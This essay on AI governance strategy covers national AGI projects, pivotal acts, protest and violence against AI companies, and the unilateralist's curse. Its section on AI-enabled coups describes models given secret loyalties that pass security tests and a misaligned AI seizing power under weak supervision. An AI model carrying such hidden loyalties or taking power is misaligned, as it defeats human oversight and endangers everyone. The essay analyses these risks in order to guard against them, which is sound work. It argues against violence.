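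A small lead might be enough to overpower everyone else if AI progress keeps accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that as growth accelerates, the ratio between the leader's capacity and its rivals' increases. For example, a country six months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's capacity if the leader's capacity has been doubling every year, and 64 times if it has been doubling every month. But the leader's staff would also have the least time to check whether each new system was safe when growth was that fast.

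Barnett and Scher suggest that a national project could reduce this danger by aiming for one specific military capability and making its AI no more powerful than that requires. Yudkowsky would reply that any AI strong enough to stop every rival is already too strong to be safe without alignment. Barnett and Scher would prefer the project to give up the race and help enforce an international halt. Some of its work would still be useful, such as securing models and controlling chips, and a government can stop one central project more easily than several companies. But giving up would be difficult, because the project's leaders would have to admit that the race they were set up to win was too dangerous to win.

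### Who wants a national project?

Barnett and Scher based their scenario partly on the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that China would race whatever America did. He also argued that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time to slow down and work on safety at the most dangerous stage. They also drew on Dario Amodei, who proposed that year that a coalition of democracies gain a military advantage through AI, limit rivals' access to chips and share the benefits with countries that joined, but did not call for companies to be nationalised. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went furthest. In November 2024 it recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

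Others support only part of this plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, but they oppose rules that could concentrate power in a few companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) proposes nationalising AI companies to take a dangerous business away from its owners. A government that owned the companies could either use them to race or close them.

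The closest thing the United States has to such a project so far is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. Officials launched it in November 2025, and CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* reports a budget of $1 billion, half of it from Japan. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, which would now be roughly $150 billion a year. Gibbons (2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*) argues that nuclear comparisons are misguiding AI policy. One difference is that the government would now have to take AI away from several rich companies already building it, which it did not have to do with the bomb.

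Merging American companies might not slow the race much. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research nonprofit Forethought, tentatively concludes that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power. The paper accepts that a single project would have no Western competitor, but teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Separate companies also have an incentive to look for faults in one another's systems.

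A national project could even create new rivals. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes how the Fable shutdown alarmed America's allies. He argues that if the best AI is essential and America is unreliable, any reasonable country would want its own, whatever the price. He has doubts about both assumptions, but a government openly using AI to dominate other countries would make both easier to believe.

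### What would stop the winner from ruling everyone?

A group that can stop every other AI project can probably overpower every other government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that the group should end the immediate danger and then leave lasting decisions to a fair process, rather than impose its own values. They expect anyone competent enough to align an AGI to see the need for this. This assumes a lot about people nobody has chosen yet. Even if the founders are sincere, someone else may take over the project. A group that can disable everyone else's computers can also resist attempts to make it keep its promise.

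In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three ways AI could let one person or a small group seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty that passes security tests and emerges later. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist. The third closely resembles the strategy for a pivotal act.

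Their proposed safeguards fit that strategy to different degrees:

| Safeguard | Would it fit a plan to stop all other projects? |
|---|---|
| Rules that prevent AI from helping anyone seize power | Not if a company acts alone; possibly if the law authorises the action |
| Independent audits for secret loyalties | Yes, if a secretive project lets auditors in |
| Access to the best AI for several institutions | Partly, since legislators, courts and allies could share one project's AI |
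| Government purchases of AI from several independent developers | No, if the project has absorbed or closed the others |

An AI that refuses to take part in a coup should also refuse to attack a foreign company's data centre on the orders of its developer's chief executive. To carry out a pivotal act, a company would have to remove that refusal or write an exception for itself, and anyone who later controlled the company could use the exception too.

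Secrecy also makes an AI harder to supervise. A commenter on the coup research pointed out that someone using AI to seize power can't rely on many people to supervise it, because most people oppose the plan. They have to trust the AI, which makes it easier for a misaligned one to take power for itself. A company preparing a secret pivotal act would be in the same position. Another commenter, on *AI-enabled coups*, cautioned that even warnings about coups could be misused, because a leader who fears one might put allies in charge of AI companies or race faster.

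A national project could adopt more of the safeguards than a company could. Congress could authorise each use of force in advance, courts could review it, and officials from different branches could each hold part of the access needed to give the AI an order. These checks would make the project slower and harder to keep secret, and they would protect Americans much better than they would protect people in other countries. Other countries would be safe only if they had a veto too, and a project with foreign inspectors and vetoes would be close to the kind of treaty it was meant to replace.

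## Would law-breaking, sabotage or violence by private persons help?

People who don't control an AI system, hold public office or sit on a company's board can still break the law. Civil disobedience is open and non-violent, and the people who commit it accept their punishment. Sabotage destroys property, usually in secret. Violence injures or kills people, or threatens to. The philosopher John Rawls, who wrote the best-known account of civil disobedience in 1971, thought that protesters who act openly and accept punishment show respect for law in general, even while breaking a particular law. A saboteur who hides shows no such respect, and an attacker violates the victim's most basic rights. Evidence or arguments for one kind of law-breaking should therefore not be used to support another.

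### What has happened so far?

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small Californian group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, and cited them when they refused to move. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that in June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. She received 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from the building. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said the judge had dismissed one of the four charges, interfering with a business, because of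 free speech concerns.

Kaufmyn argued necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger as saying that the jury rejected the defence. In California, a defendant who claims necessity must show, among other things, that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. A juror could therefore have believed everything Russell said about AI and still convicted her because she could have protested from the pavement.

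The most serious incident happened on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas set fire to a gate at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The man was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and advocated crimes against AI executives, according to court filings described in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. He faces federal charges and state charges, including attempted murder at the state level.

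The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer calls the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No verdict has been reported, so the prosecutors' account of what he did and why remains an allegation. Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, and the reports do not connect them with opposition to AI.

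In late 2025, San Francisco police also warned that a member of Stop AI might be a violent threat to OpenAI. He disappeared, and nobody in the group had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stop AI said at the time of the warning that it had expelled him and reported its own concerns to the police.

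PauseAI, which organises protests, and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. The article adds that the suspect had been active on a PauseAI online forum two years earlier. That is weak evidence that the group influenced him, but it shows why even strictly peaceful groups need a plan in case a member starts talking about violence.

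### Can civil disobedience help?

Kaufmyn's blockade harmed OpenAI very little, and she suffered most of the consequences. Her punishment drew attention that the protest had not. When her trial began, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to answer Stop AI's emailed invitation to a press conference. When she went to jail in August, the Guardian covered it and NDTV relayed the story to readers in India.

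But OpenAI conceded nothing. Stop AI has since begun demonstrating outside City Hall because, as Kaufmyn put it, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Legislators seem a better target because they can restrain every company, whereas a blockade that stops work at one company lets its rivals gain ground.

Breaking the law also does less to show the public what AI protesters object to than it often did for the civil rights movement. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 were breaking the rule they objected to, so anyone who saw the police remove them also saw the injustice. Stop AI does not object to trespass laws, so onlookers who see people blocking a door at OpenAI have to believe in the danger already to understand why.

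Rawls thought that people should normally turn to civil disobedience only after legal appeals have failed. In Britain and the United States, legal appeals have recently produced bills, hearings and a proposal for inspections. Protesters can reply that these are too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away, which is fair if they have good grounds for that forecast. This argument supports a peaceful blockade much better than anything more harmful, because if the forecast is wrong, the blockade will have caused only a few hours' inconvenience and a short jail sentence.

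The legal risk varies a lot. Seven people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in a pro-Palestinian protest in 2024 were tried for felonies as well as misdemeanours. The jury convicted them of several misdemeanours, and the felony charges ended in a mistrial (David 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail*). Protesters who expect a week in jail could therefore face a much longer sentence, and a small group can't easily spare its organisers for a year.

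### Do extreme stakes justify extreme means?

The argument for going further starts from the widely accepted view that it can be right to use force to stop a murderer. Krueger told Stop AI's supporters that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", although he concluded that the supporters should take non-violent action. If a training run really would kill eight billion people, and hurting one person were the only way to stop it, refusing might seem like caring more about one's own innocence than about everyone's lives. Anyone who calls AI an extinction risk and rejects violence needs to answer this argument.

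One answer is that the comparison with a murderer fails. People may use force to defend others when an attack is imminent, force is necessary, and it will stop the attack. An engineer at an AI company is one of thousands, working lawfully on something that might contribute to a disaster at an unknown date. Many engineers believe their work makes that disaster less likely. Hurting one of them would not stop it, so even on the attacker's beliefs, the act would not be defence of others.

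Another answer appeals to rights. On the strictest view, nobody may kill an innocent person even to save many others. More moderate philosophers think rights can give way when enough lives are at stake, and Robert Nozick, who defended very strong rights, left open whether people might violate them to avert a moral catastrophe. But the moderate view does little to justify an attack on an AI company, because it is about cases in which violating someone's right averts the catastrophe, and such an attack would at most change the probability of catastrophe very slightly.

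When the stakes are this high, a mistaken attack could cause as much harm as a successful one could prevent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,200 lives on average, so to someone who counts only expected lives, a single killing looks justified if it helps at all. But suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 5% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.05 points because it turns legislators against a safety law. On average, the attack raises the risk by 0.005 points, which amounts to 410,000 deaths. Nobody could supply real numbers, and although high stakes make it more important to know whether an act helps or harms, they don't make it easier to find out.

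Anyone with a frightening enough theory could also use this reasoning. For example, a person who believes that a safe superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year could cite those deaths to justify attacking people who campaign for a pause. Most of us would want that person to be stopped by a rule against violence that applies whether or not their forecast is correct. People worried about AI can hardly ask for an exception based on their own forecasts.

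People who were certain of catastrophe have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The famines that followed were far smaller than he predicted. Widespread fear of overpopulation helped justify India's sterilisation drive of 1975 to 1977, in which officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, believed that industrial technology was destroying human freedom and had to be overthrown. He killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, and newspapers printed his manifesto, but the technology industry kept growing.

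These cases show that feeling certain is a bad guide to whether drastic action is justified, and that victims have still been harmed when the forecast turns out to be wrong. They do not show that fears about AI are wrong.

### Would sabotage or violence slow AI development?

Frontier developers are hard to stop because they can replace almost everything they lose. Several companies are close to the frontier, they all have copies of their work, and researchers who leave take their knowledge to the next employer. If sabotage delayed the leading company by three months and its nearest rival were one month behind, it would delay frontier progress by a month at most, and the new leader might be less careful.

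Even states, which have far more resources than any private group, have struggled to stop technical programmes through sabotage or violence. Stuxnet seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme only briefly. Assassins killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel, but the programme continued. Iran had far fewer nuclear specialists than the AI industry has engineers.

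Private coercion can seriously damage a single business. From 1999, some animal-rights activists used threats and violence against people connected with Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, and brought it close to collapse. But the British government intervened to keep the company running, Britain and the United States passed laws aimed at such campaigns, and courts imprisoned the organisers. The company survived and animal testing continued. Governments would have even more reason to rescue a frontier AI developer, because they regard such companies as important to national security.

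Repression can also affect people who have damaged nothing. Britain banned the group Palestine Action under terrorism law in July 2025, after members broke into an air force base and damaged aircraft. Police then arrested well over a thousand people for showing support for the group, many for holding signs. American prosecutors are already treating the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. After a successful attack on a data centre, officials might scrutinise every group that warns of extinction, including those that brief legislators.

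Juries are sometimes more sympathetic than governments. In November 2026 a London jury cleared five climate activists of conspiring to smash windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters, according to the activists' own account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026). Another jury failed to reach verdicts on seven of eight people tried over a Palestine Action raid on an arms factory. Novara Media's *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026) says that defendants in the case had already spent up to 18 months in prison, and that the seven could face a retrial. Property damage is still risky for the people who do it, and neither jury was deciding whether it had worked.

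Attacks can also win sympathy for their targets. After the fire, Altman published a photograph of his family and asked critics to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". But voters were still hostile to AI at the midterms seven months later, so a single attack may win little sympathy if nobody is hurt, though a death would probably win more.

Moderate campaigners worry more about the damage to cooperation, and with good reason. An attacker would threaten the employees who signed the letter about pacing development, or their colleagues, and frightened staff are less likely to talk to outsiders or leak evidence of danger. Companies would have a good excuse to hide their sites and turn away inspectors. The risk is even greater between states, because a government whose data centre burned down might blame a foreign rival and end talks about the verification that any treaty would need.

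### What does research on violent protest show?

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Wasow also studied the violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, using rainfall in the same way as the Tea Party study. He estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, perhaps enough to decide that year's close election for Richard Nixon.

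Wasow attributes much of the difference to news coverage. Reports of non-violent protest focused on civil rights, especially when police or mobs attacked the marchers, while reports of violent protest focused on crime and disorder. By this account, peaceful protesters gain most when the authorities overreact. Stop AI did not gain this advantage in San Francisco, where the police offered it the use of the pavement.

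Violence does not always produce a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Support for spending on public schools rose, apparently because the riots prompted more Black and white residents to register and vote. But riots involve thousands of people with a visible grievance, which politicians may try to address. A lone attacker or a secret cell gives politicians no similar reason to make concessions.

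In the best-known comparison of whole movements, published in 2008, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people and make it easier for soldiers and officials to change sides.

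Critics argue that the data may overstate the advantage of non-violence, because people may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, and peaceful movements that fail early may never grow large enough to be counted. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that many supposedly non-violent campaigns for democracy included riots or stone-throwing. Alexei Anisin (2020) argued that the advantage of non-violence shrinks once one adds missing campaigns and counts those with such unarmed violence separately. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that success rates had fallen since 2010, to below 34% for non-violent campaigns and about 8% for violent ones. The criticisms weaken the case for strict non-violence, but they offer little support for armed violence.

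A different argument is that extremists help moderates by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 participants in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property or violence, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

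This is evidence for the value of a radical group, but it covers only what people say about a moderate group shortly after reading a description. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest reduced support for the movements that used it, so the same act could raise support for a moderate group and lower support for the cause. In real conflicts, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) found that armed groups alongside large peaceful campaigns had no consistent effect on whether those campaigns won, and tended to reduce the number of people taking part.

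None of this research covered campaigns about AI, which differ in important ways from those studied. Voters in 1968 already knew the civil rights movement, and the participants in the experiments could see that the moderate and radical groups were separate. Most people couldn't name an organisation working on extinction risk from AI, so an attack might determine how they see the whole cause instead of making its moderates look good. Most of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied needed huge numbers of people to make a country ungovernable, whereas campaigners against superintelligence need a few governments to pass and enforce laws, and some thousands of specialists to cooperate with them.

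The evidence allows modest hope for civil disobedience. A disciplined, non-violent blockade might make a group like ControlAI look moderate to the officials it meets, and it puts nobody in danger. The only encouraging evidence for sabotage is the contrast effect in the experiments, but sabotage would probably provoke repression, and companies can easily rebuild. The moral objections to violence against people would remain even on a favourable reading of the research.

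### Can people favour state force and reject private force?

Some readers thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was inconsistent in supporting government air strikes on data centres but opposing attacks by private people. They asked why a danger great enough to justify bombing a data centre wouldn't also justify a citizen burning one down.

Private sabotage differs from a government-backed ban partly in its results. A ban can apply to every developer at once and for years, while a citizen can delay one company for a while and may make a ban harder to get. Even someone who believes that extinction is nearly certain without a treaty can recognize that arson doesn't bring a treaty closer.

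The other part concerns authority. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a state that announces its rules lets others avoid force by complying. Officials also have to produce evidence, courts can correct them, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote the law. A private attacker accuses, judges and punishes alone, and the victim cannot comply or appeal. Most people already reason this way about ordinary crime. They want the police to arrest burglars but don't want their neighbours to shoot suspected ones. International enforcement has fewer of these protections, which is a reason to build inspections and appeals into a treaty before anyone has to use force.

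A critic might object that this assumes governments will act, and so far they mostly haven't. Their inaction can justify more protest, and perhaps open disobedience by people willing to go to jail for it. But it doesn't give a private person the evidence, the reach or the right to do by violence what only a law could.

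## How should people choose among strategies that can backfire?

Some of the people who warned earliest about AI later founded or financed the companies now building it. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and praised *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk, who had been giving similar warnings. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

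Other companies have similar histories. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk for the century. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting more caution, and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much work on existential risk, led their first large funding round. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after he signed the letter supporting a six-month pause.

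In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because Altman was teasing a critic. His 2015 email is stronger evidence because he wrote it before anyone was arguing about blame, but he may have tailored it to the recipient, a rich man whose fears he knew.

There is good evidence that the warnings contributed to the founding of OpenAI, but nobody has measured whether they brought AGI closer, or by how much. Google had a large AI group from 2011, bought DeepMind in 2014 and invented the transformer in 2017, so it would probably have built large language models without any push from OpenAI. Hassabis and Legg wanted to build AGI anyway. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made its rivals hurry, and Yudkowsky himself thinks the company's founding badly damaged humanity's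 chances. The warnings also produced most of the safety researchers and funders described earlier.

The 2015 email suggests that stressing AI's danger rather than its importance, as Dickens recommends, isn't enough to avoid creating another OpenAI. Altman already believed AI was dangerous, but he also believed that nobody could stop it and that some developers would be safer than others. Advocates also need to offer a believable way to stop or slow AI and reasons to doubt that good intentions make a developer safe.

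### Can opponents use the same leverage?

Many strategies increase control over AI companies, and that control can pass to people with opposite aims. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the same act to make a developer remove its safeguards.

The developer was Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use the technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Officials also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation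 normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused to give way, and the Pentagon applied the label in March under two different laws. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The two courts that have since ruled on the label disagree:

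| Court | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco, 27 August | Struck down the label under one law, and blocked Trump's wider ban | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September | Upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic's restrictions would make military operations fail |

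Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier shouldn't decide how an army operates, and even the judge in San Francisco agreed that it may choose another supplier. But the appeals court's reasoning applies well beyond this case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation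 Upheld* (2026) says it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Every developer trains its own models, and most build in some refusals, so the Pentagon might use the same argument against any company whose safeguards it disliked.

Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against the company. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the threat from frontier models when it urged the court to side with the Pentagon.

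There is still a case for giving governments power over AI companies, since only governments can bind every developer in a country. But people who propose a new power should consider how an official who wanted fewer safeguards could use it. Such an official could easily misuse a general power to dictate what a model may refuse, but would find it hard to turn a duty to publish test results against safety. Companies should also have a chance to reply, so they can correct officials' mistakes. The San Francisco judge found that the Pentagon had misunderstood Anthropic's technology, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if given that chance.

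### Why do harmful acts happen when everyone means well?

Suppose 20 groups are each considering an act that would do harm, such as publishing a dangerous research result to alert the public. Each studies the question separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would do good. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%.

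Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, an act has a true value *V*, and each of *N* groups estimates it as *V* plus a random error. A group acts if its estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative and each group has a chance *p* of wrongly getting a positive estimate, then

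chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The act can happen even if no group is selfish, reckless or biased, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The more groups there are, the more mistaken the most optimistic one is likely to be. If the act's true value is −1 and the groups' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the act worthwhile. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is roughly 50%.

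One historical case in the paper resembles the founding of OpenAI. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormous explosion possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

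The 64% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. People worried about AI often read the same essays and know one another, so 20 groups might amount to five independent judgements, which would lower the figure to 23%. A mistake in what everyone reads can also mislead all 20 groups at once.

### What are the remedies?

The simplest remedy is to talk before acting. Groups that share their evidence may stop disagreeing, and someone who learns that 19 others have decided against a plan has a good reason to reconsider it. But sharing everything may be slow, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous.

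A group can also correct for the curse on its own, as sensible bidders do at an auction. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a group should ask how good an act would be if every other group had judged it less favourably, and proceed only if it still looks good. Under the paper's assumptions, a single group should act whenever its estimate of the act's value is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

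Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people go along with the group's decision even if they still disagree with it, or "comply in action, defy in thought". People could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced broadly accepted guidelines.

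One objection to deciding by majority vote is that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include the public, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

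*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better way to decide when the curse matters. It matters most when no later check will catch the mistake. A chemist who finds a promising drug can usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials are designed to catch dangerous side effects. Armstrong thinks such checks are likely to be missing with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. This would justify much more caution about publishing a method for training dangerous models than about starting a newsletter.

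### What if anyone can block a good act?

By the same arithmetic, requiring unanimous consent can block good acts. If a good act needs the consent of all 20 groups, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example, and the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty would create the same problem.

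The best rule is usually somewhere between letting anyone act and letting anyone object. Here is how four rules would work for the 20 groups, if their mistakes were independent:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 64% | almost none |
| Three groups must approve | 8% | almost none |
| A majority must approve | almost none | almost none |
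| All 20 must approve | almost none | 64% |

Requiring three groups to approve a plan instead of one removes most of the danger and rarely stops a good plan. Requiring a majority is safer still, but organising a vote takes time, and groups that rejected the idea long ago might not bother to take part. For most decisions, it would be enough for a group to find two others that understand the subject, have no stake in the plan and think it is a good idea.

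Strategies are prone to different failures. One group can publish a dangerous result, bring a lawsuit that sets a bad precedent or damage a data centre, so people should hesitate before doing any of these alone. A law or treaty needs the support of hundreds of people, many of whom can stop it. Someone who asks a legislator for a new law is therefore unlikely to impose their own mistake on the world, and shouldn't give up because a few colleagues object.

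### Four tests for a strategy

**Does the strategy help under several views of the risk?** Better computer security is useful whether the main danger is a misaligned AI, a terrorist or a rival state. An American national AI project looks good to someone who thinks that alignment is fairly easy and that China will race whatever happens, but very bad to someone who doubts either claim. People disagree so much about AI that if a strategy relies on several contested beliefs, at least one of them is probably false.

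**Can people reverse it?** The curse is worse for irreversible acts because nobody can correct the most optimistic group's mistake. A legislature can amend a bad law, which is why Dickens worries little about imperfect bills, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Founding an AI company is also very hard to undo, as Musk found when he asked a court to reverse OpenAI's restructuring. Reversibility also lets opponents undo good measures, so a safeguard that works should be harder to remove than an experiment.

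**Will it produce results before AGI arrives?** According to the summary of Dickens's review, forecasts give transformative AI a 25% to 75% chance of arriving within five to ten years, but much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI takes more than 15 years to arrive. A project that needs 12 years is worth half as much if there is a 50% chance that AGI comes first. Speed can also backfire, because a campaign that uses up its credibility on a prediction for 2028 will be in a poor position if AGI arrives in 2040.

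**Does it leave other strategies intact?** *Ways to buy time*, a 2022 forum post about slowing AI down, recommends talking to the researchers who build it, but warns that doing this badly could make those researchers lose respect for the whole field. It also warns that meetings between safety researchers and AGI researchers could produce ideas that speed AI up. The post suggests that one or two very capable teams should organise such meetings, while five or more could demonstrate failures in existing models. In general, it recommends that most people work on projects that can do little harm. One commenter thought that about half of the post's suggestions would do more harm than good if done badly.

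The last test deserves the most weight. A strategy that fails wastes its own money and staff time, but one that turns legislators, researchers or foreign governments against the cause also damages the work of people who had no say in it. Private violence fails this test, and when it kills someone, it also fails the test of reversibility. A strategy that does badly on only one of the other three tests may still be worth trying.

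### Should people prefer safe options or bold ones?

Todd looks for measures that would help, or at least do no harm, according to many points of view. He avoids plans that require winning a contest against other people, since a campaign to pause AI and a campaign to speed it up may simply cancel out. Among the measures that remain, he favours those that are most neglected compared with the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He ends up with eleven priorities. The second column is not his, and gives one way in which each could go wrong:

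| Todd's priority | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Speed up research on aligning and controlling AI | It makes more powerful models easier to sell |
| Reveal what AI can do, through outside tests and tracking of compute | Impressive results encourage rivals |
| Agree on red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch | Whoever holds the switch misuses it |
| Prepare for an international slowdown | Companies hurry to finish before it starts |
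| Keep a balance of power, and work towards sharing the benefits | More countries join the race |
| Protect models from theft | Outsiders find it harder to see what a developer is doing |
| Prevent the worst engineered pandemics | Research on defences reveals new methods of attack |
| Prepare for questions that follow AGI, such as how to treat digital minds | It takes people away from more urgent work |
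| Prepare to use AI for all of this | People trust a misaligned AI |
| Alert the public and train more people | Some of them decide to build AI |
| Improve the list | Study becomes an excuse for delay |

Todd writes that every intervention has drawbacks, and that anyone confident of doing good is mistaken. Most of the list still does well on the four tests, because much of it is preparation that governments could leave unused.

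Dickens makes the opposite choice because he thinks recommendations that everyone can accept tend to be weak. He accepts that strong ones make sense only to people who share certain beliefs. He thinks a moratorium on frontier AI is the best outcome, and wants advocates to draft bills that would be enough on their own to prevent extinction, since there may be only a few years left. He also suggests banning AI systems that improve themselves, and thinks most people would lose little they care about as a result.

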